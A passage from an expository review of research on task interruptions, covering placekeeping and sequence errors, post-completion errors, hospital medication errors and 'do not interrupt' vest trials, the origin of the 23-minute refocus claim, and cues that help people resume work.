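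After every interruption in these tests, the computer put the primary task back on the screen, so nobody had to remember to return to it. The model is still relevant to prospective memory, because it implies that the newest goal will continue to direct what a person does if nothing primes the old one. This is consistent with Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment, in which some students moved on to the next block of questions, and performance improved greatly when a message marked the end of the interruption.

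The role of decay in such failures is less clear. In experiments by Einstein, McDaniel and others on delayed intentions, people remembered about equally well after delays of 5 to 40 seconds, and a 20-second interruption did no more harm than a 10-second one. Monk and colleagues, who point out these results, suspect that counting successes is too coarse a measure to reveal decay, since someone who takes half a second longer to remember still counts as having remembered. Another possibility is that decay mainly affects how fast people resume, while the presence of a cue determines whether they resume at all.

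## Losing one's place in a sequence of steps

A person who resumes a task quickly may still make a sequence error by skipping or repeating a step. Psychologists use the term "placekeeping" for the skill of keeping track of one's position in a procedure and choosing the correct next step.

### How people choose the next step

Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, propose that people choose the next step by first remembering the step they just completed, then using that memory to look up what follows it in their long-term knowledge of the procedure.

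A person can make an error either in recalling the last step they completed or in selecting the next one. Every completed step leaves a memory, and these memories differ mainly in age. The newest is usually the most active, but activation fluctuates, so the person sometimes recalls an older one and repeats a step. Remembering a step then primes the next one and, more weakly, the ones after it. If a later step happens to be more active than the next one, the person skips ahead.

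Suppose a nurse uses this checklist to give a liquid medicine:

1. Check the patient's name.
2. Pour the dose into a cup.
3. Give it to the patient.
4. Record the dose in the log.
5. Lock the medicine trolley.

A colleague asks her a question just after she has given the dose. When she returns, she remembers giving it, but step 5 comes to mind instead of step 4, so she locks the trolley and leaves. Locking the trolley doesn't show her that the log entry is missing. Altmann and Trafton mention that such a skip can lead to a repeat, because someone who finds no entry in the log may give a second dose.

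If she instead remembered pouring the dose as her last step, she would go to give the medicine, find the cup empty and realize her mistake. But if the last step she remembered was checking the name, she would pour another dose and give it unless the patient stopped her.

The nurse can therefore detect a repeated step when the result of the earlier action gets in the way of doing it again, but she can detect a skipped step only when a later step needs the missing result, which may be too late. For example, an airplane can taxi without its flaps extended, so taxiing did not alert the crew at Detroit to the skipped step.

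### Interruptions of a few seconds

Sequence errors are hard to study because people seldom make them in familiar procedures. Altmann and Trafton cite a coffee-making experiment in which errors reached only 4% even when interruptions came at the most disruptive moments. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) therefore designed a task with steps in an order that everyone knows but no cues on the display to help people keep their place.

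Each letter of the word UNRAVEL stands for a decision about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, the student decides whether a character is underlined or in italics; for N, whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it; and for R, whether a character is red or yellow. After L, the student starts again at U. Every display allows all seven decisions, so students have to remember which comes next. Each of the 14 answers has its own key, so the researchers can tell from a key press which step the student thought was next.

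Every six steps on average, a box replaced the display and the student had to type a short code. Two hundred students typed four characters each time, and another hundred typed two.

| Average length of interruption | Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | Sequence errors on the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

After an interruption, the students were no more likely than usual to give a wrong answer to the decision they had chosen, so they had lost their place without losing their general concentration. They also hardly slowed down. The first step after the longer interruption took 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for later steps, and there was no reliable delay after the shorter one. Measuring only the resumption lag would therefore have made the shorter interruption seem harmless.

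Most earlier experiments found the opposite, with long delays and few errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the richer displays in many of those experiments let people take time to work out where they were. They also think all the steps in UNRAVEL are highly active in memory because students have used each one within the last 20 seconds or so, so a wrong step can come to mind as quickly as the right one.

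Decay alone cannot explain the errors after the shorter interruption, which lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues think typing the code displaced the current step from the student's attention, so that step stopped priming the next one.

The students had no record of their progress and did not learn of individual errors, and the experimenters asked anyone who scored above 90% in a block to go faster. These percentages are therefore not estimates for trained operators using a visible checklist. The comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted steps is more informative. It shows that even an interruption as short as switching off a ringing phone could make someone lose their place.

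Interruptions also changed the direction of the errors. During uninterrupted work, students skipped a step more often than they repeated one. Just after an interruption, they tended to repeat the step they had finished rather than skip one, although this difference was reliable only for the longer interruptions. In *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*, Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015) explain the change by supposing that each step leads directly to the next during uninterrupted work, and that people need to recall their last step only after an interruption.

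In one model, each completed step leaves a memory. When an interruption begins, the person retrieves the latest of these memories and rehearses it, which can prevent an error when they resume. But if they retrieve an older one by mistake, each rehearsal strengthens it, and they return with a clear memory of the wrong step.

An interruption may also confuse people about what they were rehearsing. When Altmann and Trafton asked 150 people how they had kept their place in the UNRAVEL task, 125 said they repeated something to themselves. Of these, 54 repeated the step they had just done, 65 repeated the next step, and six did both at different times. Someone who returns with only "N" in mind may not be sure whether step N is finished or still to do.

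### One-second pauses

In the same experiment, Altmann and Trafton tested whether slowing people down would help them keep their place. The screen went blank for one second after half of the steps, chosen at random. People made fewer sequence errors after these pauses, even though the pauses could have acted as very short interruptions. There were six kinds of sequence error, ranging from going back three steps to skipping three. The error rate, averaged across the six kinds, was 0.610% without a pause and 0.525% after one, a reduction of about 14%. People also responded about a quarter of a second faster after a pause, which made up for only part of the one-second delay.

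Altmann and Trafton propose that the pause makes the last step stand out from earlier ones. The original version of their model predicted the reverse, because new memories lose activation faster than old ones. Suppose the memories of the last two steps are three and six seconds old and equally well rehearsed. By the formula for activation, the newer memory's activation is 0.35 higher. If both decay for another second, the difference shrinks to 0.28 and repeats become more likely, but if only the older one decays, the difference grows to 0.42.

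The results fell between these two cases. The best fit had the newer memory starting to decay about two-thirds of a second into the pause, which would give a lead of 0.37 in the example. Altmann and Trafton suggest that the last step stays in a person's attention while the screen is blank, or that the person uses the time to strengthen the memory of it. A typing task would prevent both, which may be why a one-second pause helped while a 2.8-second typing interruption did harm.

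Altmann and Trafton added this protection to the model only after seeing the results. To check that it did more than add an adjustable parameter, they tried a different one in the original model, and that version still failed their test. But a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the original model, even though that model predicts that pauses do harm. They reject the criterion because it does not account for what a parameter does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that short pauses help a little than for this explanation of why they help.

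### Forgetting the last step

Some steps are easy to forget even without an interruption. For example, a person may take their money from a cash machine and walk away without their card. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call this a post-completion error, because the forgotten step comes after the person has achieved their main goal.

Byrne and Bovair studied these errors with a computer game in which players fired a weapon at enemy ships. Players had to switch on a tracker before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. Some also had to remember letters while they played. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that players with high working memory capacity and no letters to remember failed to switch the tracker off about 15% of the time. The figure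 was about 75% for players with low capacity who also had to remember letters.

Byrne and Bovair propose that the main goal keeps the smaller steps active in memory. Destroying the ship satisfies that goal, so the remaining step is no longer kept active just when the player needs to remember it. The player is then more likely to forget it if they have other things to keep in mind.

Li and colleagues used a simulated doughnut machine to test the effect of interruptions. Participants had to use its five compartments in a fixed order, selecting each one before entering any settings. After reading a report on the finished doughnuts, they had to clean the machine before turning to a second computer for the next order. On some orders, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted the work. The table shows how often the 31 participants made three kinds of error.

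| Error | No interruption | Interruption earlier in the order | Interruption just before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to clean the machine | 8.6% | 8.9% | 29.8% |
| Going to the wrong compartment | 0.6% | 1.1% | 22.6% |
| Forgetting to select the compartment | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% |

An interruption just before the last step, cleaning the machine, raised the error rate by about 21 percentage points, and one just before a change of compartment raised it by about 22. So interruptions were no more harmful at the last step than at the others. People forgot the cleaning more often mainly because it was easier to forget even without an interruption. The finished order and a signal to fetch the next one may also have drawn them away from it.

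An interruption earlier in the sequence did little harm because people who resumed correctly still had other steps to do before cleaning, and the last of these could remind them to clean. But interruptions did not make people more likely to forget to select a compartment. Li and colleagues suggest that people remember this requirement as a fact about the machine, not as part of the sequence, a distinction the memory-for-goals model does not make. The evidence for this distinction is thin because people forgot to select a compartment only three times immediately after an interruption.

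In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, the machine needed cleaning after only a third of the orders, and participants learned which ones from a notice at the start. They forgot to clean it on 27% of these orders, compared with 16% of all orders in the first experiment. Participants had less practice at the cleaning step, but they also had to remember the notice, so it is unclear which change caused the extra errors.

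Byrne and Davis (2006), whose work Li and colleagues review, tried to reduce post-completion errors in the weapon game with praise, criticism and retraining, but none of these helped more than practice alone. The errors disappeared when Byrne and Davis changed the game so that players had to switch off the tracker before completing the task. A cash machine that returns the card before dispensing the money uses the same solution.

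### Activation and neural networks

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, explain how people keep their place in a task without assuming separate memories for completed steps. They used a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to simulate routine tasks such as making coffee. The network receives information about the scene and produces the next action. Its internal units feed back into one another, so their pattern of activity carries traces of what has happened so far. Random noise can distort this pattern until it resembles the one for another situation, and the network then continues as if it were in that situation.

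The two accounts predict different errors. Under the network account, most errors should be actions that would suit a similar situation, as when someone making coffee continues as if they were making tea. These errors should be most common at the transitions between parts of a task. The activation account instead predicts that people will most often repeat the step they have just completed, and that errors will be rarer the further the mistaken step is from the correct one.

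*A memory for goals model of sequence errors* (Trafton, Altmann and Ratwani) compared these accounts using a task much like the doughnut machine, in which 15 students filled orders for ships. Students made errors on 9.3% of their first actions after a 15-second interruption, compared with 0.9% on uninterrupted orders. In 63.5% of the errors, they repeated the part of the task they had just finished. The activation account predicted this, whereas the researchers argue that the network account does not strongly predict which errors will be most common. However, only 11 students made any errors, and the decline in errors with distance from the correct step was weak.

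The decline was clearer in the UNRAVEL task, but it does not settle the question, because a network could also confuse neighbouring steps if their patterns are similar. A better test is the change from mostly skips during uninterrupted work to mostly repeats after an interruption. The activation account attributes skips and repeats to different processes, so an interruption can affect them differently. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a single process might have difficulty producing both patterns of error, but they did not run a network on the task to test this.

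*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* extends the activation account to a wider range of these results. It describes a single model that combines activation with Byrne and Bovair's idea of limited working memory. The model reproduces skipped and repeated steps, the effect of interruptions on post-completion errors, and Byrne and Bovair's results with the weapon game.

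The experiments favour the activation account partly because the UNRAVEL and ship tasks each have only one sequence, so students had no similar routine to slip into. At work, people know many overlapping routines, and a pilot who turns to the usual heading instead of the assigned one has followed the wrong routine. The network account easily explains this error, but memory of the most recent step does not.

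## Whether interruptions at work are harmful, neutral or beneficial

In the laboratory, an interruption of less than three seconds can make people lose their place. Field studies give less consistent results. One study found nearly three times as many clinical errors when doctors were interrupted, another found no difference when nurses were interrupted, and office workers describe some interruptions as helpful. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

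### What counts as an interruption, and what counts as harm

Hospital observers usually count an interruption only if something outside the person makes them stop one task for another, but their exact criteria differ. *Time is of the essence*, a study of trainee doctors in internal medicine, counted a pager call as an interruption only if the doctor stopped mid-task to answer it. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) also counted noise and missing supplies if they made a nurse stop.

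When a nurse keeps preparing a medicine while answering a question, many observers record this as multitasking because the nurse has not stopped the task. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* describes multitasking as a common response to interruptions during medication work. A study that leaves it out therefore gives an incomplete account of how nurses respond to interruptions.

Harm from an interruption can mean an error, a delay, abandoned work or strain, and avoiding one of these may cause another. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* gives the example of a radiologist returning to a half-read case. Starting again should take longer but gives the radiologist a second look at part of the case. Continuing from the stopping point saves time, but the radiologist may skip a part they wrongly believe they have checked. A researcher who measured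 only time would conclude that interruptions do more harm to radiologists who start again, even though those radiologists are being more careful.

Figures for abandoned work also vary widely. In a 2010 study by Johanna Westbrook's group, observers followed 40 emergency doctors for 210 hours and found that they did not return to 18.5% of their interrupted tasks. In *Time is of the essence*, observers recorded 968 interruptions but only 36 interrupted tasks that the doctors never completed. Emergency work may be different, but the length of observation may also matter, because an observer who leaves early can record a task as abandoned when the doctor finishes it later. Neither figure is a rate of forgetting, since one of the 36 cases, for example, was a conversation with a patient that a doctor left because of a cardiac arrest.

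### Why interrupted tasks seem to take longer

The emergency doctors were interrupted 6.6 times an hour, and interrupted tasks took longer than uninterrupted ones. This would be true even if interruptions had no effect, because a longer task leaves more time for one to occur. If a pager goes off at random about every ten minutes, a doctor who spends ten minutes on a discharge summary will probably hear it, while one who signs a form in ten seconds almost certainly won't. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and according to MedicalSearch, the study was the first on interruptions to doctors to account for it.

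The correction reversed the result. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that doctors completed tasks with one interruption in about half the time they would otherwise have taken. The researchers suggested that the doctors hurried to make up for lost time. They did not measure how well the doctors did the tasks, so the doctors may have worked more efficiently or left things out.

### Interruptions and errors in hospitals

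In another 2010 study, Westbrook's group found that interruptions to nurses giving medicines were associated with 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) studied prescribing in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*. Observers shadowed 36 doctors in a Sydney emergency department for 120 hours and recorded every task and interruption. A pharmacist who had not seen these records checked the 239 medication orders that 28 of the doctors wrote. The orders contained 27 clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, and 181 legal or procedural errors, such as an unapproved abbreviation.

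Doctors who were interrupted while prescribing made clinical errors at 2.8 times the usual rate. Interruptions had no clear effect on procedural errors, but doctors who multitasked made 86% more of them. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions do more harm to clinical decisions, such as choosing the right drug, because these take more thought than procedural details, such as writing the right abbreviation.

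The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 27 clinical errors, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 6.5. The same analysis found that doctors who had slept less than usual made 16 times as many clinical errors. That effect seems too large to be accurate, which is a reason for caution about the figure for interruptions too.

Busy periods could also explain the association. A crowded department produces more interruptions and more haste, so errors might rise along with interruptions without being caused by them. Westbrook and colleagues measured crowding by the ratio of patients to doctors, weighted by urgency, and found no association with errors. This is evidence against crowding as the explanation, but a doctor may have a complicated patient even when the department is quiet. That doctor takes longer to write the prescription, which leaves more time for an interruption,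 and is also more likely to make an error. The analysis included the patient's age as a rough indicator of complexity, but age can capture only part of it. An error can also cause an interruption, as when a nurse stops a doctor to question a dose.

Observers can make such explanations less likely by measuring more of the circumstances, but they cannot exclude them all. They also need enough uninterrupted work for comparison. In *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals*, observers watched nurses during 56 medication events. Nurses made a procedural failure in 34% of the events and a clinical error in 3.6%, but 99% of the events included an interruption, which left almost no uninterrupted events for comparison.

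Berdot and colleagues had far more data and found no association between interruptions and errors. In the main part of their study, in four French hospitals, they observed 6,026 opportunities for error, nearly all of them doses that a nurse gave or should have given. Nurses made an error on 76 of 1,099 interrupted doses (6.9%) and 322 of 4,927 uninterrupted ones (6.5%). But they did not count giving a dose at the wrong time as an error, because they considered such errors hard to observe and of little consequence to patients. Lateness is one of the errors an interruption seems most likely to cause.

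### When the researcher controls the interruption

Experiments avoid the problem of busy periods because the experimenter decides when to interrupt. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, significantly more nurses made medication errors when interrupted than when left alone, according to *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*. Westbrook and colleagues cite another simulation in which every anaesthetist who immediately responded to an interruption then failed to check a blood product before transfusing it.

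Results for diagnosis are mixed. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites one study in which interrupted radiology trainees were 12% more likely to make diagnostic errors in their final reports, and others in which interrupted emergency doctors took longer but were no less accurate. Doctors may be able to recover by rereading the case, but a nurse who loses her place in a series of checks may have no way to see which ones she has done.

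Experiments show that interruptions can cause errors, but not how many patients they harm. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies of emergency departments, only one of which directly examined task errors. Most of the evidence concerned matters such as workload, stress and disrupted work, and several studies did little to separate the effects of interruptions from those of other conditions. Klanjšek and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish that distractions, including interruptions, harm patients.

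### Trials of measures to reduce interruptions

If interruptions cause many errors, preventing them should reduce errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, tested a package of measures on four randomly chosen wards out of eight in an Adelaide hospital. The package called for nurses to wear a vest while giving medicines, and for staff, patients and visitors to learn about the risks of interrupting them. Interruptions fell, but the researchers did not measure errors. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial, the researchers think hospitals should weigh the size of the reduction, and its likely effect on errors, against the cost and the alternatives.

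Berdot and colleagues measured errors in a trial that randomly assigned 29 hospital units to have nurses wear vests or to continue as usual. The vest had "Do not interrupt, I am preparing medication" on the back, and a poster explained the vest to visitors. Nurses wore it for 90% of the doses that observers saw in the vest units, but neither interruptions nor errors fell.

The table compares these trials with a Dutch study by Verweij and colleagues, which had no control group, and with the chemotherapy simulation.

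| Measure | Interruptions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vest and education, Adelaide | From 56% to 38% (control wards: 59% to 57%) | Not measured |
| Vest and poster, France | From 13.4% to 15.0% of doses (control units: 23.8% to 20.8%) | From 4.9% to 7.1% of doses (control units: 6.4% to 6.2%) |
| Vest, before-and-after study | Fell by 75% | Fell by 66% |
| Redesigned checks, simulated chemotherapy | Continued | Nurses who misjudged a syringe's volume: from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19 |

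The French trial is good evidence that a vest and poster alone did not work there, but because interruptions did not fall, it cannot show how fewer interruptions would have affected errors. The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large improvement. Berdot and colleagues planned for a 45% drop in errors, a figure from a study of barcode scanning, which blocks some errors directly. Of the 29 unit nurses who answered a survey, 93% agreed that interruptions lead to errors, but 55% thought the vest was not useful and 28% thought it attracted more interruptions.

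The large improvement in the before-and-after study is less convincing because other things may have changed in the meantime. The most common errors in that study, such as failing to identify the patient or giving a dose at the wrong time, were also ones the French trial did not count.

Other measures have reduced interruptions more than the French vest did. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review and meta-analysis from 2025, includes a study by Mortaro and colleagues in which a combination of measures cut interruptions from 17.3 to 9.1 per medication round. Some hospitals have nurses prepare medicines in a separate room, which also reduces interruptions. For offices, a researcher in Zurich developed FlowLight, a desk light that uses keyboard and mouse activity to estimate whether a programmer is concentrating and, if so, signals colleagues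 to wait. *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, a post by the software blogger alexriosme, reports that FlowLight reduced interruptions by 46% in a field study with more than 400 participants. None of these figures shows that people did better work.

In the chemotherapy simulation, the researchers left the interruptions in place and worked with staff to redesign the checks. Fewer nurses then made errors, though 58% still misjudged the syringe's volume. So redesigning checks can reduce errors without reducing interruptions, at least in a simulation where errors were very common to begin with.

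### The 23-minute claim

Popular articles often claim that it takes 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. The figure comes from Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine. She told Gallup that her group shadowed 36 managers, financial analysts, software developers, engineers and project leaders for three days, timed their activities to the second, and grouped the activities into "working spheres", which are roughly projects.

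The workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They did about two other tasks before going back, so the average measures how long they were away from their work, not how long they took to concentrate once they had returned. It also leaves out work they did not resume that day.

According to the interview, the workers switched to a different working sphere every 10 minutes and 29 seconds on average. Two tasks of that length would take about 21 minutes, which accounts for most of the 23 minutes. If people needed 23 minutes to regain their focus, these workers would hardly ever have been focused.

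The number's meaning changed as others repeated it. UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016), which summarizes a Quartz article, still describes it as the time people take to return to their work and mentions the two intervening tasks. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarizes a Forbes article, describes it as the time needed "to fully regain focus".

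alexriosme objects that nobody has found a published paper containing the figure. This makes it hard to check, for example, whether a few very long absences raised the average. But the interview says plainly enough what Mark's group measured, and the mistake lies mostly in later versions.

### How long programmers take to edit again

Better evidence of a delay comes from programming. In a 2011 paper, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed more than 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. According to alexriosme's account, programmers took roughly 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. When interrupted while editing a method, a small unit of a program, they resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. They began editing without first looking through other parts of the code in only 7% of sessions.

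The time a programmer takes to make the first edit after an interruption is not a resumption lag, because a programmer who opens a file to read it has already gone back to the primary task. Programmers also read for long periods when nobody has interrupted them. To estimate how much time the interruption added, researchers would have to subtract the usual time between edits, as Trafton and colleagues did for the actions in their computer game. Even so, the recordings suggest that programmers need minutes rather than seconds to rebuild their understanding of a program.

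### Interruptions that help

The office workers Mark studied called an interruption a distraction if it concerned a different working sphere. If it concerned the work they were already doing, they called it an interaction and considered it beneficial. Mark also studied 17 NASA engineers who worked in one room and designed a spacecraft in nine hours instead of six months. She attributes the speed partly to their catching mistakes immediately. But putting the whole team in one room changed many other things, so the case is little evidence of the value of interruptions themselves.

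Cockpit observations provide better evidence that an interruption can correct an error. Dismukes and Berman report 13 cases in which a pilot failed to call for a checklist, and in 10 of them the other pilot suggested it. Klanjšek and colleagues found several emergency department studies that described interruptions as clinically useful, for example because they passed on information or were meant to prevent errors. These descriptions often relied on clinicians' opinions, and Klanjšek and colleagues caution that they do not show that patients did better.

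A measure that stops all interruptions could therefore do harm. Berdot and colleagues cite a study by Palese and others in which patients reported that nurses' vests discouraged them from communicating urgently. The Adelaide trial targeted only interruptions unrelated to the medicines, which were the great majority of all interruptions.

Studies that count only the interrupted person's delays and errors can also miss benefits to someone else. A doctor who stops writing a discharge summary to tell a colleague about a patient's allergy loses a minute, but the colleague may avoid a serious mistake as a result.

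There is less evidence that interruptions help by relieving monotony. Jett and George count breaks as a kind of interruption, and someone doing repetitive work may well return from one refreshed. But a pleasant change isn't necessarily useful. Mark recalls setting aside three hours to write a paper about interruptions and getting nothing done on it. She spent the time on small chores instead, perhaps because finishing each one was gratifying.

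### Why many interruptions do little harm

People at work can often decide when to respond to an interruption. Klanjšek and colleagues report that emergency staff defer some interruptions, refuse others and redirect some to coworkers. In Mark's study, office workers interrupted themselves about 44% of the time. This at least let them choose the moment, although choosing has drawbacks too.

Colleagues can choose a good moment to interrupt, too. Mark found that people who sat near their closest collaborators had more interruptions than those who sat apart, but worked longer in one sphere of work before switching. She explains that people in cubicles can hear when a colleague reaches a natural break, and then all come over at once. The two groups may also have had different jobs, but the finding suggests that the number of interruptions is a poor measure of disruption.

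Practice also helps, as it did for the tank game players. It does not remove the risk, since the emergency doctors in Sydney were interrupted nearly eight times an hour and presumably had plenty of practice. Doctors made about 19% fewer prescribing errors for every ten points they scored higher on a 75-point test of working memory. The difference was in errors overall, so it does not by itself show that the higher-scoring doctors coped better with interruptions.

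Workers can also use their surroundings to see where they stopped, but an interruption may change those surroundings. In Mark's example, a colleague asks for information, and by the time the worker has found it, new windows cover the screen and new papers lie on the desk.

Apparently harmless interruptions may have harmful effects that researchers did not measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress* (2008), Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that people finished interrupted work, but under more pressure and stress. The interruptions would have seemed neutral if the study had recorded only whether people finished. The emergency doctors who completed interrupted tasks in half the time may have been under similar strain, but researchers did not ask them about it.

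### Conditions that make a difference

The claim that an interruption's timing affects how harmful it is has some of the most direct experimental support. According to alexriosme, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan (2006) varied only when the interruption came. People interrupted in the middle of a task made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks, and reported up to twice as much anxiety. This fits the account of interruptions as a memory problem. A baker who takes a call after putting a loaf in the oven has no half-finished step to remember, although he still has to remember to take the loaf out.

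The effect of an interruption also depends on the type of work. When interrupted, the Sydney doctors made more errors in choosing drugs and doses but not in the routine parts of the order, and nurses in the chemotherapy simulation had trouble with checks that required exact volumes. Harm also depends on whether the mistake can be caught in time. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose on a written order, but a nurse cannot take back a dose already given.

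An interruption is most likely to help if it concerns the current task and gives the person information they lack. It is most likely to make no difference if the person can finish a step before switching and can see what remains to be done when they return. These two predictions rest more on workers' accounts and laboratory findings about memory than on workplace trials.

For these reasons, Westbrook argues in *Analysing what goes wrong*, a presentation to emergency doctors with Cameron, that blanket measures are unlikely to be useful. She recommends limiting unnecessary interruptions, training staff to manage the rest, redesigning workspaces or moving tasks elsewhere, and providing more cues to help people recover. A hospital following this advice would discourage staff from asking a nurse about the rota while she is measuring a dose, but would still want them to speak up if they saw that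 she had the wrong patient's chart.

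## Cues that help people resume

Westbrook's advice to provide more cues doesn't specify which cues would work. A cue can remind a person that a task is unfinished, or it can show where the task stopped. A kitchen timer would bring the baker back to the bread without telling him that the salt comes next. The spoon across his recipe would show him that, but only after he came back. Most experiments test only whether cues help people find their place, because the computer automatically returns the interrupted task to the screen.

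### What the memory-for-goals model requires

In the memory-for-goals model, a cue can prime a suspended goal only if the person linked the two before leaving the task. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, add that the cue must still be there when the person returns. It should also be hard to overlook and linked to few other goals. For example, a spoon that a baker uses for every ingredient is a poor reminder to add the salt.

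Cues have no such role in the rival model by Anderson and Douglass, who expect people to prepare only rarely, because preparing takes effort and people can usually work out a forgotten goal from what is in front of them. The two models therefore lead to different predictions about whether seeing the task for a few seconds just before an interruption will help people resume it faster.

### Seeing the task before leaving it

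Altmann and Trafton tested this in *Task Interruption* with 96 students who played the tank game. An alert came 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption. During that time, half the students could still see the game but could not act on it, and the other half saw only the alert on a blank screen. After 30 to 45 seconds of the radar task, both groups returned to the same display.

With two or four seconds of warning, being able to see the game made no difference to how quickly students resumed it. With six seconds, students who could see it resumed faster, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The difference was significant only with eight seconds. When Altmann and Trafton pooled all four groups, it again fell just short of significance.

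The pattern is also odd if cues help people resume. The gap opened mainly because students with a blank screen became slower as the warning grew longer, while those who could see the game did not become faster. Altmann and Trafton suggest that students who stared at a blank screen for eight seconds grew bored and let their minds wander. Their later experiment found no benefit from seeing the game, but its warnings were much shorter, so it doesn't contradict the eight-second result. Together, the two experiments offer little support for the idea that people quickly link their goals to what they see.

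### Changing the cues during the absence

Experiments with the Tower of London puzzle gave clearer results. Hodgetts and Jones again interrupted students with a short checklist about their mood, but now varied what the students could see. In one experiment, the checklist either covered the puzzle immediately, covered it after the puzzle had frozen for two seconds, or took up only a corner of the screen.

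| How the checklist appeared | Time to make the next move |
|---|---|
| No checklist | 3.50 seconds |
| In a corner, with the puzzle still in view | 4.91 seconds |
| Over the whole screen, after a two-second pause | 4.81 seconds |
| Over the whole screen at once | 6.65 seconds |

Two seconds with the puzzle before the interruption helped as much as having it in view throughout. The two-second pause saved 1.8 seconds, so the students gained no time overall, much as with the longer warnings in the tank game. Nothing on the screen announced the pause. In a pilot study, Hodgetts and Jones had warned students by changing the background colour, but the students resumed more slowly, apparently because the change drew their attention away from the puzzle.

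To test whether cues must still be there when people return to a task, Hodgetts and Jones rearranged the colours of the disks while the checklist covered the puzzle. They changed the picture of the goal to match, so the same moves still solved the puzzle. Participants took 5.69 seconds to make the next move after this change, compared with 4.83 seconds when the colours stayed the same. In another experiment, changing the disks slowed students from 5.72 to 6.62 seconds, but turning the pegs from black to pale grey had no effect. This fits the model, since students plan which disk to move and have no reason to link a move with the colour of a peg.

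The last experiment combined a three-second pause with the colour change. The pause helped students resume faster, but only if the disks kept their colours.

Recolouring the disks removes a cue, but it also gives students a reason to doubt their plan. A student who meant to move the red disk and finds a blue one in its place has reason to check the plan against the picture. Hodgetts and Jones accept that such checking may account for some of the delay. If it accounted for all of it, the change should have delayed students about as much without a pause as with one. The delay was longer after a pause, which suggests that students had used the pause to connect their next move with particular disks.

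### Marking the last action

In *Huh, what was I doing?*, Trafton, Altmann and Brock (2005) interrupted 44 students without warning during the tank game and gave cues only when the students returned to it. After each interruption, one group saw a bright red arrow pointing to whatever they had last clicked. Another group found the mouse pointer where they had left it. The rest found the pointer in the corner of the screen and had no arrow.

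The students with the arrow resumed faster than both other groups. The students whose pointer was left in place had the shortest distance to move it, but they resumed no faster than those given no cue. Trafton and colleagues suggest that people use a pointer for clicking and do not think of it as a bookmark.

They count the result as strong support for the model, but the arrow does not fit the model's requirements well, because it was not on the screen before the interruption and so nobody could have linked it with a goal. It may have worked by drawing attention to a button that the player had linked with the goal. It may instead have shown players their last action, from which they could work out the next one, as Anderson and Douglass would expect.

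Earlier experiments by Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz found little or no benefit from marking a person's place. Their participants searched a list of book titles while instant messages interrupted them. Trafton and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. The earlier experiments measured total task time, which varies too much to reveal slightly faster resumption, and participants may have used the marker to navigate the list. Hodgetts and Jones add that the messages left most of the list in view, so a marker could add little. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed all of them after seeing the results.

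### Making information harder to look up

People have little reason to memorise what they can always see. In *Improving Memory after Interruption*, Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009) tested whether a less convenient display would leave people better prepared for interruptions. Students copied a pattern of ten coloured blocks from one window to another. One group could always see the pattern. A second group had to move the mouse over a grey mask to uncover it, and a third also had to wait a moment each time.

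In the second experiment, 144 students either had to wait 2.5 seconds to see the pattern, only had to move the mouse, or had it in view. Ten seconds of addition interrupted none, 5, 15 or 25 of the 30 patterns. Students who had to wait resumed without looking at the pattern again in 22% to 53% of interrupted trials, depending on how often they were interrupted, compared with 2% to 8% for those who only had to move the mouse.

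Memory was best among students who had to wait and whose work was interrupted on half the patterns. But on patterns without an interruption, these students took 58 seconds and misplaced 2.7 blocks, compared with 25 seconds and 0.3 blocks for students who always had the pattern in view. Few workplaces would accept a display that more than doubles task time to guard against interruptions.

Morgan, Patrick and Tiley (2013), in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, used the same kind of copying task and gave some participants five seconds before the interruption began. With this delay, participants for whom the pattern was hardest to look up resumed more trials and got more moves right from memory. In a second experiment, which used an eye tracker, participants in the same condition also spent more of the five seconds looking at the pattern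 and scored higher on a memory test after the interruption.

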